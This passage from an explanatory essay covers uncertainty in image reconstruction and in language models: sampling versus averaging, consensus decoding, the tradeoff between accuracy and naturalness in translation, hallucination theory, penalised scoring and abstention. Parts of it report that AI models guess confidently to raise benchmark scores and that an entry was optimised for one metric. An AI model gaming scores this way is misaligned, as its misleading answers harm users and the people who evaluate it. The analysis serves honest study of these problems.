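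Many different images therefore fit the data. The collaboration produced thousands of them with several methods. One, CLEAN, builds an image from points of light. Others search for an image that fits the data and meets a preference such as smoothness. The last method draws samples from a posterior distribution over images. For the methods that depend on hand-chosen settings, the team surveyed a wide range of settings and tested them on simulated data made from known images.

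The large picture at the top of the published figure is the average of all these images, an orange ring with three bright patches. Below it are four smaller pictures, each the average of one group of similar images, with bars showing the size of each group. Three groups have thousands of images each and contain rings that are brightest in different places. The fourth has hundreds of images that fit the data but have no clear ring.

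A reader who saw only the top picture could easily draw a wrong conclusion. If three equally large groups each had one patch twice as bright as the rest of the ring, in three different places, their average would have three patches, each a third brighter than the rest, although no image in any group had more than one. The smaller pictures show that most of the images have a ring but that the position of the bright patches is uncertain. They also show the images without a ring, which contribute too little to the average to be noticeable there.

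The bars can't be read directly as probabilities, because most of the images came from a survey of settings and the size of a group depends partly on how many settings the team tried with each method. Testing twice as many settings that favour one shape would raise its bar without adding any evidence. The collaboration also drew on studies of how the gaps in the data, the changing gas and the blurring affect simulated sources when it concluded that there was "compelling evidence" for a ring about 50 millionths of an arcsecond across.

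### How people read samples and summaries

Experiments on charts and maps give the best evidence about how people read these displays. In 2015, Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar tested *hypothetical outcome plots*, animations that show one random draw after another. They compared these plots with error bars and with violin plots, which draw a whole distribution as a shape. For most questions about a single quantity, people were about equally accurate with all three. For questions about two or three quantities, such as how often one would exceed another, people were much more accurate with the animations.

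Error bars, like a pixel map, don't show how quantities vary together. Suppose two quantities each have a standard deviation of 1, and the second is larger by 1 on average. If they vary independently, the second is larger 76% of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.9, it is larger 99% of the time, but the error bars look the same. Someone who watches the draws can count how often the second is larger.

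In 2018, Alex Kale and colleagues tested the animations on a task closer to reading the news. People saw a sample of data over time and had to decide which of two underlying trends had produced it. They could identify the right trend from weaker evidence with animations as a guide than with static displays.

Hurricane forecasts can show uncertainty as a summary or as a set of samples. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around the forecast track and sets its width from the errors of the previous five years, so that the storm's centre should stay inside about two thirds of the time. This is close to conformal calibration with a coverage of 67%. The cone widens because the forecast gets less certain with time, but in experiments published in 2017 by Lace Padilla, Ian Ruginski and Sarah Creem-Regehr, people tended to think it meant the storm itself would grow. People who saw a set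 of possible tracks instead of the cone made judgements that better matched the underlying probabilities.

The tracks led to a different mistake, in which people judging the danger at one point could give too much weight to a single track that happened to run through it. A doctor comparing five samples of a scan may make the same mistake, since the question is usually about one spot, and one of the five may happen to show a lesion there. The experiments tested non-experts with lines on a map, so they don't establish how a radiologist would respond, but they do suggest giving the probability for that spot as a number next to the samples.

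### When the spread is too small

All these displays can fail together if the model behind them is wrong. Suppose the bell-curve signal and the noise each have variance 1, but the program uses a signal variance of only 0.1, perhaps because its training data were too uniform. Its posterior then has a standard deviation of 0.30, while the posterior average is typically off by about 0.91. Samples from this posterior are close together, a spread map is dark, and every principal direction is short, yet the program's 90% interval contains the true value only 41% of the time.

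More samples would only measure the wrong spread more precisely. Conformal calibration would detect the problem, because the errors on known cases would be three times too large, and it would widen the intervals to match. But it works only for cases like those in the calibration set. If one patient in 200 has a rare tumour that the program always removes, the intervals can contain the true value in exactly 90% of all cases, as guaranteed, and still miss it for every patient with that tumour.

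Nobody has a true image of the black hole to calibrate against. In 2024, Makoto Miyoshi, Yoshiaki Kato and Junichiro Makino reanalysed the public data with their own method and obtained an elongated shape instead of a ring. They argued that the ring was partly an artefact of the gaps between the telescopes. The four groups in the collaboration's figure can't settle that dispute, because they reflect only the collaboration's own methods and assumptions. Simulations help only for the kinds of source that somebody thought to simulate.

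## What are the counterparts of a sample and an average in language?

A language model can also give several answers to one question, and the user usually sees only one. Sampling works for text much as it does for pictures, but averaging doesn't, because no sentence lies halfway between "She died in Lyon" and "She died in Paris". The nearest substitutes for an average are a consensus answer, a less specific answer and a probability, none of which looks blurred the way an averaged picture does.

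### How a language model holds several answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the text so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose someone asks where a little-known painter died. The model answers just "Lyon" with probability 0.4, and otherwise begins "She died in". It then continues with "Paris" half of the time, and with "Lyon" or "Lille" a quarter of the time each. This gives four possible outputs:

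- "Lyon", with probability 0.40
- "She died in Paris", 0.30
- "She died in Lyon", 0.15
- "She died in Lille", 0.15

Two of these mean the same thing. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) groups outputs that express the same answer into a class, and defines the answer distribution as the probability that the model's output falls in each class. In this example, the probabilities are 0.55 for Lyon, 0.30 for Paris and 0.15 for Lille. Nobody can list everything a real model might write, so researchers estimate the distribution by sampling many outputs and counting how often each answer appears.

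A setting called the temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature *T*, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 1, the probabilities don't change, so the output is a random draw from the model's own distribution. At 0.5, if the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these become 0.69 and 0.31. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token. Always picking it is called *greedy decoding*.

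Greedy decoding resembles taking the mode but can give a different answer, because it selects the first word without comparing whole answers. In the example, it starts with "She", because that word has a probability of 0.6, and produces "She died in Paris". But the most probable output is "Lyon", which also has the most probable meaning.

A sample at temperature 1 is a true posterior sample only if the model's answer frequencies match the probabilities that the answers are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four sets of questions, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. *Base* models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On questions where such a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right roughly 70% of the time.

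Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model has missed an easy improvement. If its 70% answers were right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its training error by making those answers less probable. But it can learn this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is hard when the model reasons at length first, and calibration did become unreliable in that case. It also became unreliable after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The researchers prove part of this explanation and conjecture the rest. For the chatbots most people use, then, a sample shows what the model might say, which may differ from what is probably true.

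### Why the most probable sentence can be a bad one

For longer outputs, even the true mode can be a poor choice. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained systems to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. On average, the distinct translations among those samples accounted for only 7% to 9% of the total probability for German, and less than 1% for the other two languages. For 87% of the sentences translated from Nepali into English, all 1,000 samples were different.

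When thousands of good translations share the probability, one bad output can be more probable than any of them. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was often empty. In Eikema and Aziz's later tests, empty translations appeared among the samples for up to a third of the sentences, but typically only once in 1,000 draws. Similarly, the most probable image for Blau and Michaeli's noisy digits was often a blank square.

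Most translation systems at the time used *beam search*, which approximates the mode by keeping several promising partial sentences at each step. Its translations were usually shorter than human ones. As with pictures, samples matched the human statistics reasonably well, here in length and word choice, but were individually less accurate. These systems were small by current standards, and a modern model may concentrate its probability on fewer translations.

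### The consensus answer

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* (MBR) chooses the candidate that is most similar, on average, to everything the model might have said. If *u*(*y*, *h*) measures how good candidate *h* would be if *y* were the right answer, MBR picks the *h* with the highest value of

expected utility of *h* = Σ *p*(*y*) × *u*(*y*, *h*)

where the sum is over all possible outputs *y*. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) derives this rule from Bayesian decision theory, and notes that it uses the whole distribution instead of relying on a single sample. It needs no human answer for comparison, because the model's own outputs take that role.

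Suppose a model is unsure when and where another painter died, and the utility is the share of the two facts that are right.

| Candidate | Probability | Expected share of facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon, 1840 | 0.30 | 0.30 + ½ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.65 |
| Paris, 1840 | 0.35 | 0.35 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Lyon, 1841 | 0.35 | 0.35 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.50 |

MBR returns "Lyon, 1840", the least probable of the three, because it shares a fact with each of the others. If the utility gave credit only for an exact match, each candidate's score would be its probability, and MBR would return the mode, as Eikema and Aziz point out.

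*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the chosen output as the one at the centre of the samples. Like the posterior mean, this output minimises expected error. But MBR has to return one of the candidates, so the result is an ordinary sentence that, like a crisp digit, looks more certain than it is. Someone who reads "She died in Lyon in 1840" can't tell that the statement has only a 30% chance of being entirely right.

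In practice, a program draws samples and compares each with all the others. Thirty samples require about 900 comparisons, and *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) calls this computation a serious bottleneck. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) that, under certain assumptions, the shortfall from the best possible output shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* samples. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many samples and about 16 times as many comparisons.

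Eikema and Aziz compared the methods using METEOR, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. The last column shows the score the program could have achieved if it had used the human translation to choose the best of the 30 samples.

| Test sentences | Beam search | One sample | Consensus of 30 samples | Best of 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German and English | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
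| Nepali or Sinhala and English | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

The consensus was much better than a single sample, and better than beam search where the systems had little training data. However, MBR used METEOR as its utility, so it had an advantage when scored by METEOR. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns of the same bias, and WMT, an annual translation contest, bases its official ranking on human judgement instead.

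### A less specific answer

Another substitute for the average is a statement of what the competing answers have in common. Lyon, Paris and Lille are all in France, so in the first example "She died in France" has a probability of 1, compared with 0.55 for "She died in Lyon". A less specific answer is always at least as likely to be true as any of the answers it covers, because its probability is the sum of theirs.

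This answer is less informative, and anyone who already knows that the painter lived in France may learn little from it. The candidates also may not share a useful description. If the model's candidates were Lyon and Boston, it would have to write "Lyon or Boston". A reader also can't tell whether "France" means that the city is unknown or that the writer thought the country was enough. A smooth patch in a restored photograph is ambiguous in the same way.

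### The average of a claim is its probability

For a yes-or-no claim, an exact average does exist. Give the claim the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If it is true with probability *p*, its average value is

1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*

The posterior mean of a claim is therefore its probability, which is 0.55 for "She died in Lyon". The usual results about squared error apply. Stating 0.55 gives an expected squared error of 0.25, always answering "true" gives 0.45, and answering "true" or "false" at random with the model's probabilities gives 0.50, twice the minimum.

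A claim can't have a truth value of 0.55, just as nobody writes a digit that is a grey blend of a 5 and a 6. But people know how to read a probability. A faint mark on an averaged scan might be an unlikely lesion or a lesion that really is faint, whereas a painter can't have 55% died in Lyon, so the number can only express uncertainty. (This advantage disappears with vague claims, such as "She was a great painter", which may be partly true.)

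A list of separate probabilities doesn't show how the claims depend on each other. In the example with two facts, the model gives Lyon and 1840 a probability of 65% each. If the two were independent, both would be true 42% of the time, but the model gives the pair a probability of only 30%. A map of pixel-by-pixel spread likewise doesn't show how the pixels depend on each other. The problem is easier to fix for claims than for pixels, because a user can ask for the probability of "She died in Lyon in 1840" as a single claim.

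*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an AI system around such averages. This "Scientist AI" would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. It would consider many theories that could explain its data and average their predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and only one implies that a planned action will cause harm. A system that arbitrarily adopted one theory might report no danger. The average gives a 50% chance of harm, so a safety check could block the action.

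*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design for statements that are either true or false. The system would return a probability, either directly or by averaging over a sample of explanations, and could also decline to answer. It would label most text as "someone claimed this", to avoid confusing what people often write with what is true. An ordinary language model does not separate the two. The proposal is still far from a working system, since the paper gives requirements for the labelling step but no complete algorithm.

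A single probability also hides the reason for the uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner who knows that an event's probability is either 0 or 1 but not which. If both are equally plausible, the average is 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. One observation would tell the learner which probability is correct, but past tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one. Kirchhof and colleagues want language models to explain why they are uncertain, which options remain and what information would help, which a single number can't convey.

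An average over theories also cannot replace a theory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) accepts that averaging prevents overconfidence in a single "best" model, but argues that science also needs explicit, interpretable theories. It suggests using an average for prediction and searching separately for compact laws to test. It also warns that a high posterior probability shows only that a model is better than its rivals, and all of them may be wrong.

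### Accuracy and naturalness in translation

*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, by Flamich, Vilar, Peter and Freitag, extends Blau and Michaeli's theory to translation. Suppose Δ measures how far an output differs in meaning from the source text, a human translation or both. A system's *accuracy* is

*A* = −(average of Δ over source texts and outputs)

Its *naturalness* is

*N* = −*D*(*Q*, *R*)

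where *Q* is the distribution of all its outputs, *R* is a distribution of text in the target language, and *D* is a distance between the two. Perfect naturalness is zero. Like realism in images, naturalness is a property of the system, not of one sentence, and it doesn't require the output to be correct.

Whoever evaluates the system chooses *R*. The distribution of text originally written in the target language may be a better standard than the distribution of human translations, which often sound slightly foreign.

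The accuracy-naturalness function gives the best accuracy available at each level of naturalness:

*A*(*N*) = the maximum accuracy over all systems with naturalness at least *N*

The main theorem adapts both parts of Blau and Michaeli's Theorem 3 to scores where higher is better. *A*(*N*) never rises as *N* grows, and if *D* is convex, the curve is concave, so it never falls below a straight line between two of its points. The proof of concavity again mixes two systems at random. Near either end of the curve, a small gain in one score can again require a large loss in the other.

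As with images, a flat curve would satisfy both parts, so Flamich and colleagues give two further arguments for a conflict. One is that what counts as natural English shouldn't depend on the language a text was translated from. If *R* is fixed independently of the source language, the most accurate system's outputs would match it only by coincidence. This is plausible, but some of the mismatch may come from subject matter rather than style. German news mentions Berlin more often than English news does, so an observer could recognise even flawless translations from German.

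The other argument is a theorem that applies when *R* is the distribution of human translations. If the source doesn't determine the translation, no measure of accuracy can guarantee that the most accurate system stays perfectly natural when the mix of texts changes slightly. The proof closely follows the one for images.

Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The natural English translation, "My teacher is nice", omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd. Any one writer might use the phrase "female teacher", but a system that always translated *Lehrerin* this way would use it far more often than English writers do.

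This conflict differs from the one over a blurred digit because the German leaves no doubt about the teacher's sex. It arises because English speakers don't normally mention a teacher's sex, and in a longer text a translator can often avoid it by writing "she" in the next sentence. Translating "My teacher is nice" into German is closer to image restoration. German usually requires *Lehrer* or *Lehrerin*, so the translator has to add a detail missing from the source. The neutral word *Lehrkraft* avoids the guess but sounds official.

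### Evidence from the WMT24 contest

Flamich and colleagues tested the theory on the English-to-German part of WMT24, the 2024 contest, using Gemini 1.5 Flash to generate 1,024 translations of each source text. They measured the translations' accuracy with chrF, which compares their strings of characters with those of a human translation, and with Comet, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. To measure naturalness, they used a small language model, Gemma2 2B, to calculate how surprising each word was on average, and compared the results with those for 20,000 German news texts.

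They then varied the weight on naturalness from 0.0001 to 10,000 and, at each weight, picked the translation with the best combined score for each source text. As the weight rose, naturalness improved and accuracy fell, along a concave curve.

The shape of this curve is weak evidence for the theorem, because picking the best weighted sum from a fixed set of candidates always produces a concave curve that never rises. The curve is informative because it isn't a single point, which means that for at least some sentences, the most accurate candidate was not the most natural one. The curve is also too optimistic, as Flamich and colleagues note, because they chose each translation using the human reference, which a real system can't do. All the systems in the contest fell below it.

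The human ratings are better evidence. Flamich and colleagues took errors that professional raters had marked in three language pairs and sorted them into errors of accuracy and errors of fluency. Among weaker systems, the more accurate ones were also more fluent, but among the best, the more accurate ones tended to be less fluent, most clearly from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. However, systems at the frontier of two scores must show this pattern, because a system that was worse than another on both would not be at the frontier. As with the image methods, no system was best at both, but a better one could still appear.

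Flamich and colleagues conclude that Unbabel, a translation company, had optimised its entry for a single score, Comet. In the preliminary automatic ranking for Czech to Ukrainian, the entry scored 0.719 on CometKiwi, a version of Comet that needs no human translation. The runner-up scored 0.683, and the next four systems were all within 0.015 of that. On MetricX, which measures error, Unbabel was only slightly ahead, with 0.9 against 1.0. In the languages with detailed human ratings, its system was strong on accuracy but weaker on fluency, and raters preferred other systems overall.

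### Does the conflict apply to factual answers?

A sharp picture of a doubtful digit has to show a definite stroke, which often means adding false detail, but a fluent sentence can leave out the doubtful fact or say that it is uncertain. For example, people write "She died in France", "She probably died in Lyon" and "Nobody knows where she died".

Language also allows more outputs that are equally accurate. If Δ compares only meaning, then "Lyon" and "She died in Lyon" have the same error, and a system can choose the more natural wording without losing accuracy. This is the exception for ties in Blau and Michaeli's theory. Much of the conflict measured between accuracy and naturalness in translation may arise because scores such as chrF penalise good paraphrases.

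The conflict still applies when every answer has to be specific. Suppose a model knows nothing about 1,000 painters except that each had a 30% chance of dying in Paris and a 1% chance of dying in each of 70 smaller towns. Answering "Paris" every time is right for 30% of them but produces an absurd set of biographies in which every painter dies in Paris. Sampling from the probabilities produces realistic proportions but is right for only about 10%. Someone inventing a population for a simulation would want the samples, but realistic proportions don't help someone asking about one painter.

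The strict form of the theorem also applies to hedged answers. Suppose the writers of a reference work express doubt in 10% of their answers, and a model that knows less has to do so in 40%. The total variation distance between the distributions of their answers is then at least 0.3, so an ideal observer could tell them apart at least 65% of the time. The model could match the writers only by sounding more certain than it should.

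But there is no good reason to require that match. The evaluator chooses *R* and could instead use the answers of careful writers who know only as much as the model does, and who would hedge just as often. Even if *R* remains the experts' answers, the extra hedges would show only that the model knows less than the experts, which readers should know. So on factual questions, a model can avoid confident guesses and still write natural prose, despite the conflict between accuracy and realism.

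## Why do language models guess when they could abstain?

A language model can reply "I don't know", so it need not invent the place where a painter died, but models often invent such details anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to predict text, which favours false statements about obscure facts. The second should remove these, but developers mostly judge models by tests on which a guess can raise the score and never lower it.

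### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024) began the argument about prediction in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider posts about what a particular person ate for lunch, where and when. No rule predicts such facts, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training data.

Suppose the training data are a million posts with one fact each, and 200,000 of the facts appear exactly once. The argument then has three steps:

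1. Take one post out at random. Its fact is missing from the remaining posts only if it appeared once, which happens 20% of the time. So about 20% of future posts will state facts that the training data don't contain.
2. A good predictor of posts has to allow for this, so it gives a total probability of about 20% to statements it has never seen.
3. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Almost all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements, and the model produces them at that rate when it writes posts of its own.

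The theorem makes this precise. For at least 99% of training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of documents, *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*, *F* is the number of true facts, and *H* is the number of possible false statements. If there are a million false statements for every true one and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound for the lunch posts is 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%.

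The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Every document contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true. The documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
- After training, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. (A weaker version of the theorem allows some differences.)
- False statements far outnumber true ones. For birthdays, with only 364 false dates for each true one, the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is useless.
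- The model writes without a prompt.

"Calibrated" also has a special meaning here. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a certain probability occur in real text, on average, with that probability. This is closer to realism in images than to giving accurate odds. A program that only repeated facts from its training data would never hallucinate, but it would give no probability to new facts, so its miscalibration would be at least about 20% and would cancel the first term. A system that replied "I don't know" whenever someone asked about an unfamiliar lunch would also predict lunch posts poorly, though it would be a more honest source of information. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a question-answering system must hallucinate, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it that way.

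The bound also explains only some false statements. Authors advertise their papers, so most references appear many times in the training data. The bound gives no reason for a model to invent references like these, yet models have invented many. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may be too small to store every title accurately.

### Why writing is harder than checking

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to questions and to training data that include "I don't know". A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. Both versions connect writing a true statement with recognising one.

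Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid responses and the other half are random plausible errors. Any language model can take it. If there are *E* possible errors, we label a response "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and "error" otherwise. The theorem is

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid responses and *δ* is a form of miscalibration that ordinary training tends to make small.

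The bound can be tight, as when a model is asked for a birthday it has no information about. The model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so we label every date an error, which is wrong for the half of the test items that are valid. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random date is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

The connection suggests which errors to expect. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Counting letters is hard for some models because they process text as tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that spelled the word out first got the right answer. Arbitrary facts have no pattern to learn, so the new theorem again ties the error rate to the share of facts that appear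 only once, and it does cover birthdays. If that share is 20% and there are 100 million training examples, the corrections subtract only about two percentage points from a calibrated model's bound.

Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't eliminate guessing. The people who wrote the data abstain when they lack an answer, which may have little to do with whether the model can answer. A model that imitates them will answer about as often as they do, including on questions that they could answer but it can't.

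Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no further training. A program that answered what it could from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Something else must explain why models still guess after further training.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one, WildBench, gave a little.

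Scoring models only on accuracy can rank the less reliable one higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no available answer, so the incentive to guess will remain even as models improve.

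The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. They choose a confidence threshold *t* and score a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table applies this to the answer "Lyon" from the previous section, which had a probability of 0.55. It also compares two models on 1,000 questions. Both know 600 of the answers. One abstains on the other 400, and the other guesses and is right on 40 of them.

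| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score for "Lyon" | Total for the model that guesses | Total for the model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 640 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 280 | 600 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.80 | −440 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.50 | −2,600 | 600 |

The calculation is the same as for the doctor deciding whether to follow up a possible lesion. No confidence threshold suits every use, so Kalai and colleagues want to include one in each question. A model can then guess in a quiz and abstain where errors are harmful.

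Right-or-wrong scoring undoubtedly rewards guessing. It is plausibly the main reason guesses persist, since developers choose training methods and models partly by their scores, but nobody has shown this by training the same model under both kinds of scoring for a full development cycle. Kalai and colleagues instead tested whether a developer would have reason, based on scores, to adopt a safeguard. Four models from 2025 answered the SimpleQA questions, either directly or with a check in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent.

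| Model | Accuracy with no stated rule, directly → with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, directly → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the check based on accuracy alone but adopt it based on the penalised score.

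### How often models guessed in late 2026

One prominent test, AA-Omniscience, already penalises errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025 because ordinary scoring encourages models to attempt every question. At the time, all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question incorrectly than correctly.

The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it replies. The first three figures in this table come from the firm's articles of October and November 2026, and the last two from its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

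| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The low figures show that a leading model can abstain on most of the questions it would get wrong. The comparison isn't quite fair because the effort settings differ. If the two figures for Gemini 4 Carbon come from the same version of the test, more reasoning made that model guess more.

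A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean many false answers. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), at 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. It must therefore get about 12% wrong and leave about 9% without a full answer, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57% (12 ÷ 21), close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. A model that answered only 40% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 20% would give just as many false answers. The net score also makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, so a developer could raise both the score and the hallucination rate by having a model give answers it is 60% confident in instead of withholding them.

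A model can also achieve a low rate by refusing almost every question, so a low rate doesn't prove that the model can detect which of its answers would be wrong. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%.

Companies also publish their own rates, which measure other things. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), early versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and a version later that day gave 2%. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. These rates are not comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

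### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

Stating the penalty works only if models act on it. The four models in the *Nature* study did so to some extent. They abstained more as the threshold rose, and stating a penalty of 1 improved all their scores, with Grok 4's rising the most, from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

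Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions, saved at different stages of training, from four families of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention barely changed with that line in place (−0.8 percentage points) and fell without it.

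A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one, but one version broke this rule on up to 40% of the questions. The models also mostly ignored the threshold when they didn't have to estimate their own knowledge. Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.04.

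These models are much weaker than the leading ones, and the *Nature* study suggests that larger models respond better. Even so, Moon's experiment shows why a rise in abstention is poor evidence that a model has weighed the stakes, since the wording that offers the option to abstain may have caused the rise.

### What inside a model favours answering

A model may lean towards answering even when it has detected a problem with the question. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two scores that a model computes before it writes its first word, one for the most likely opening word of an answer and one for the most likely opening word of an abstention. The larger score predicted whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

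Ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were tested on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The gap between the scores for answering and abstaining was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models contained information about which questions were answerable. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the score for answering was still at least as high as the score for abstaining.

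To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues strengthened or weakened parts of each network and checked which ones affected the gap. About 5% typically did. Parts in the earlier layers made the model more likely to answer, and parts in the later layers made it less likely, but often not by enough to reverse the decision. A small separate program that used the activity of these parts as input made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did, and wrongly abstained much less often.

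They also found that amplifying the parts of a model that favour answering by a factor of ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the parts that favour abstaining by a factor of 1,000 hardly reduced unjustified answers. This counts against the explanation that the signal for abstaining is just too weak. When a model wrongly answers, the parts that favour abstaining may not be pushing towards abstention at all. The questions tested either had no definite answer or lacked a necessary document. The mechanism may differ for questions whose answer exists but was never learned by the model, such as one about an obscure painter.

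### What conformal abstention guarantees

If models don't follow thresholds reliably, a separate program can decide which answers to show. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt to language models the conformal method used to produce intervals and masks for images.

One method scores how uncertain each answer is, for example by how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. It scores the model's answers to a set of calibration questions with known answers, then sets a cutoff so that a chosen share of the scores, say 60%, are at or below it. For a new question, the program shows the model's answer if its score is at or below the cutoff, and otherwise replies "I don't know". If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the probability that the program answers it is 60% or slightly more.

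This first guarantee concerns how often the program answers, not how often it is right. The second is a lower limit on the share of correct answers among those it shows:

(share of correct answers kept ÷ share of questions answered) × overall accuracy

Suppose a model is right on half of the calibration questions and the program answers 60% of questions. If the cutoff keeps 90% of the correct answers, the accuracy limit is (0.9 ÷ 0.6) × 0.5, or 75%. If the uncertainty score doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones, the cutoff keeps only 60% of the correct answers and the limit is 50%, the same as answering every question. So a user can't simply demand 95% accuracy. The method gives the accuracy for a given cutoff, and raising that accuracy without answering fewer questions requires a better uncertainty score or a better model.

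The formula also treats the accuracy on the calibration questions as exact. With 1,000 questions, that accuracy could easily be off by three percentage points. Xu and colleagues improved the uncertainty score by measuring how strongly each answer drew on the parts of the network thought to store facts. Across six sets of questions, an average of 25% of the answers shown were still wrong.

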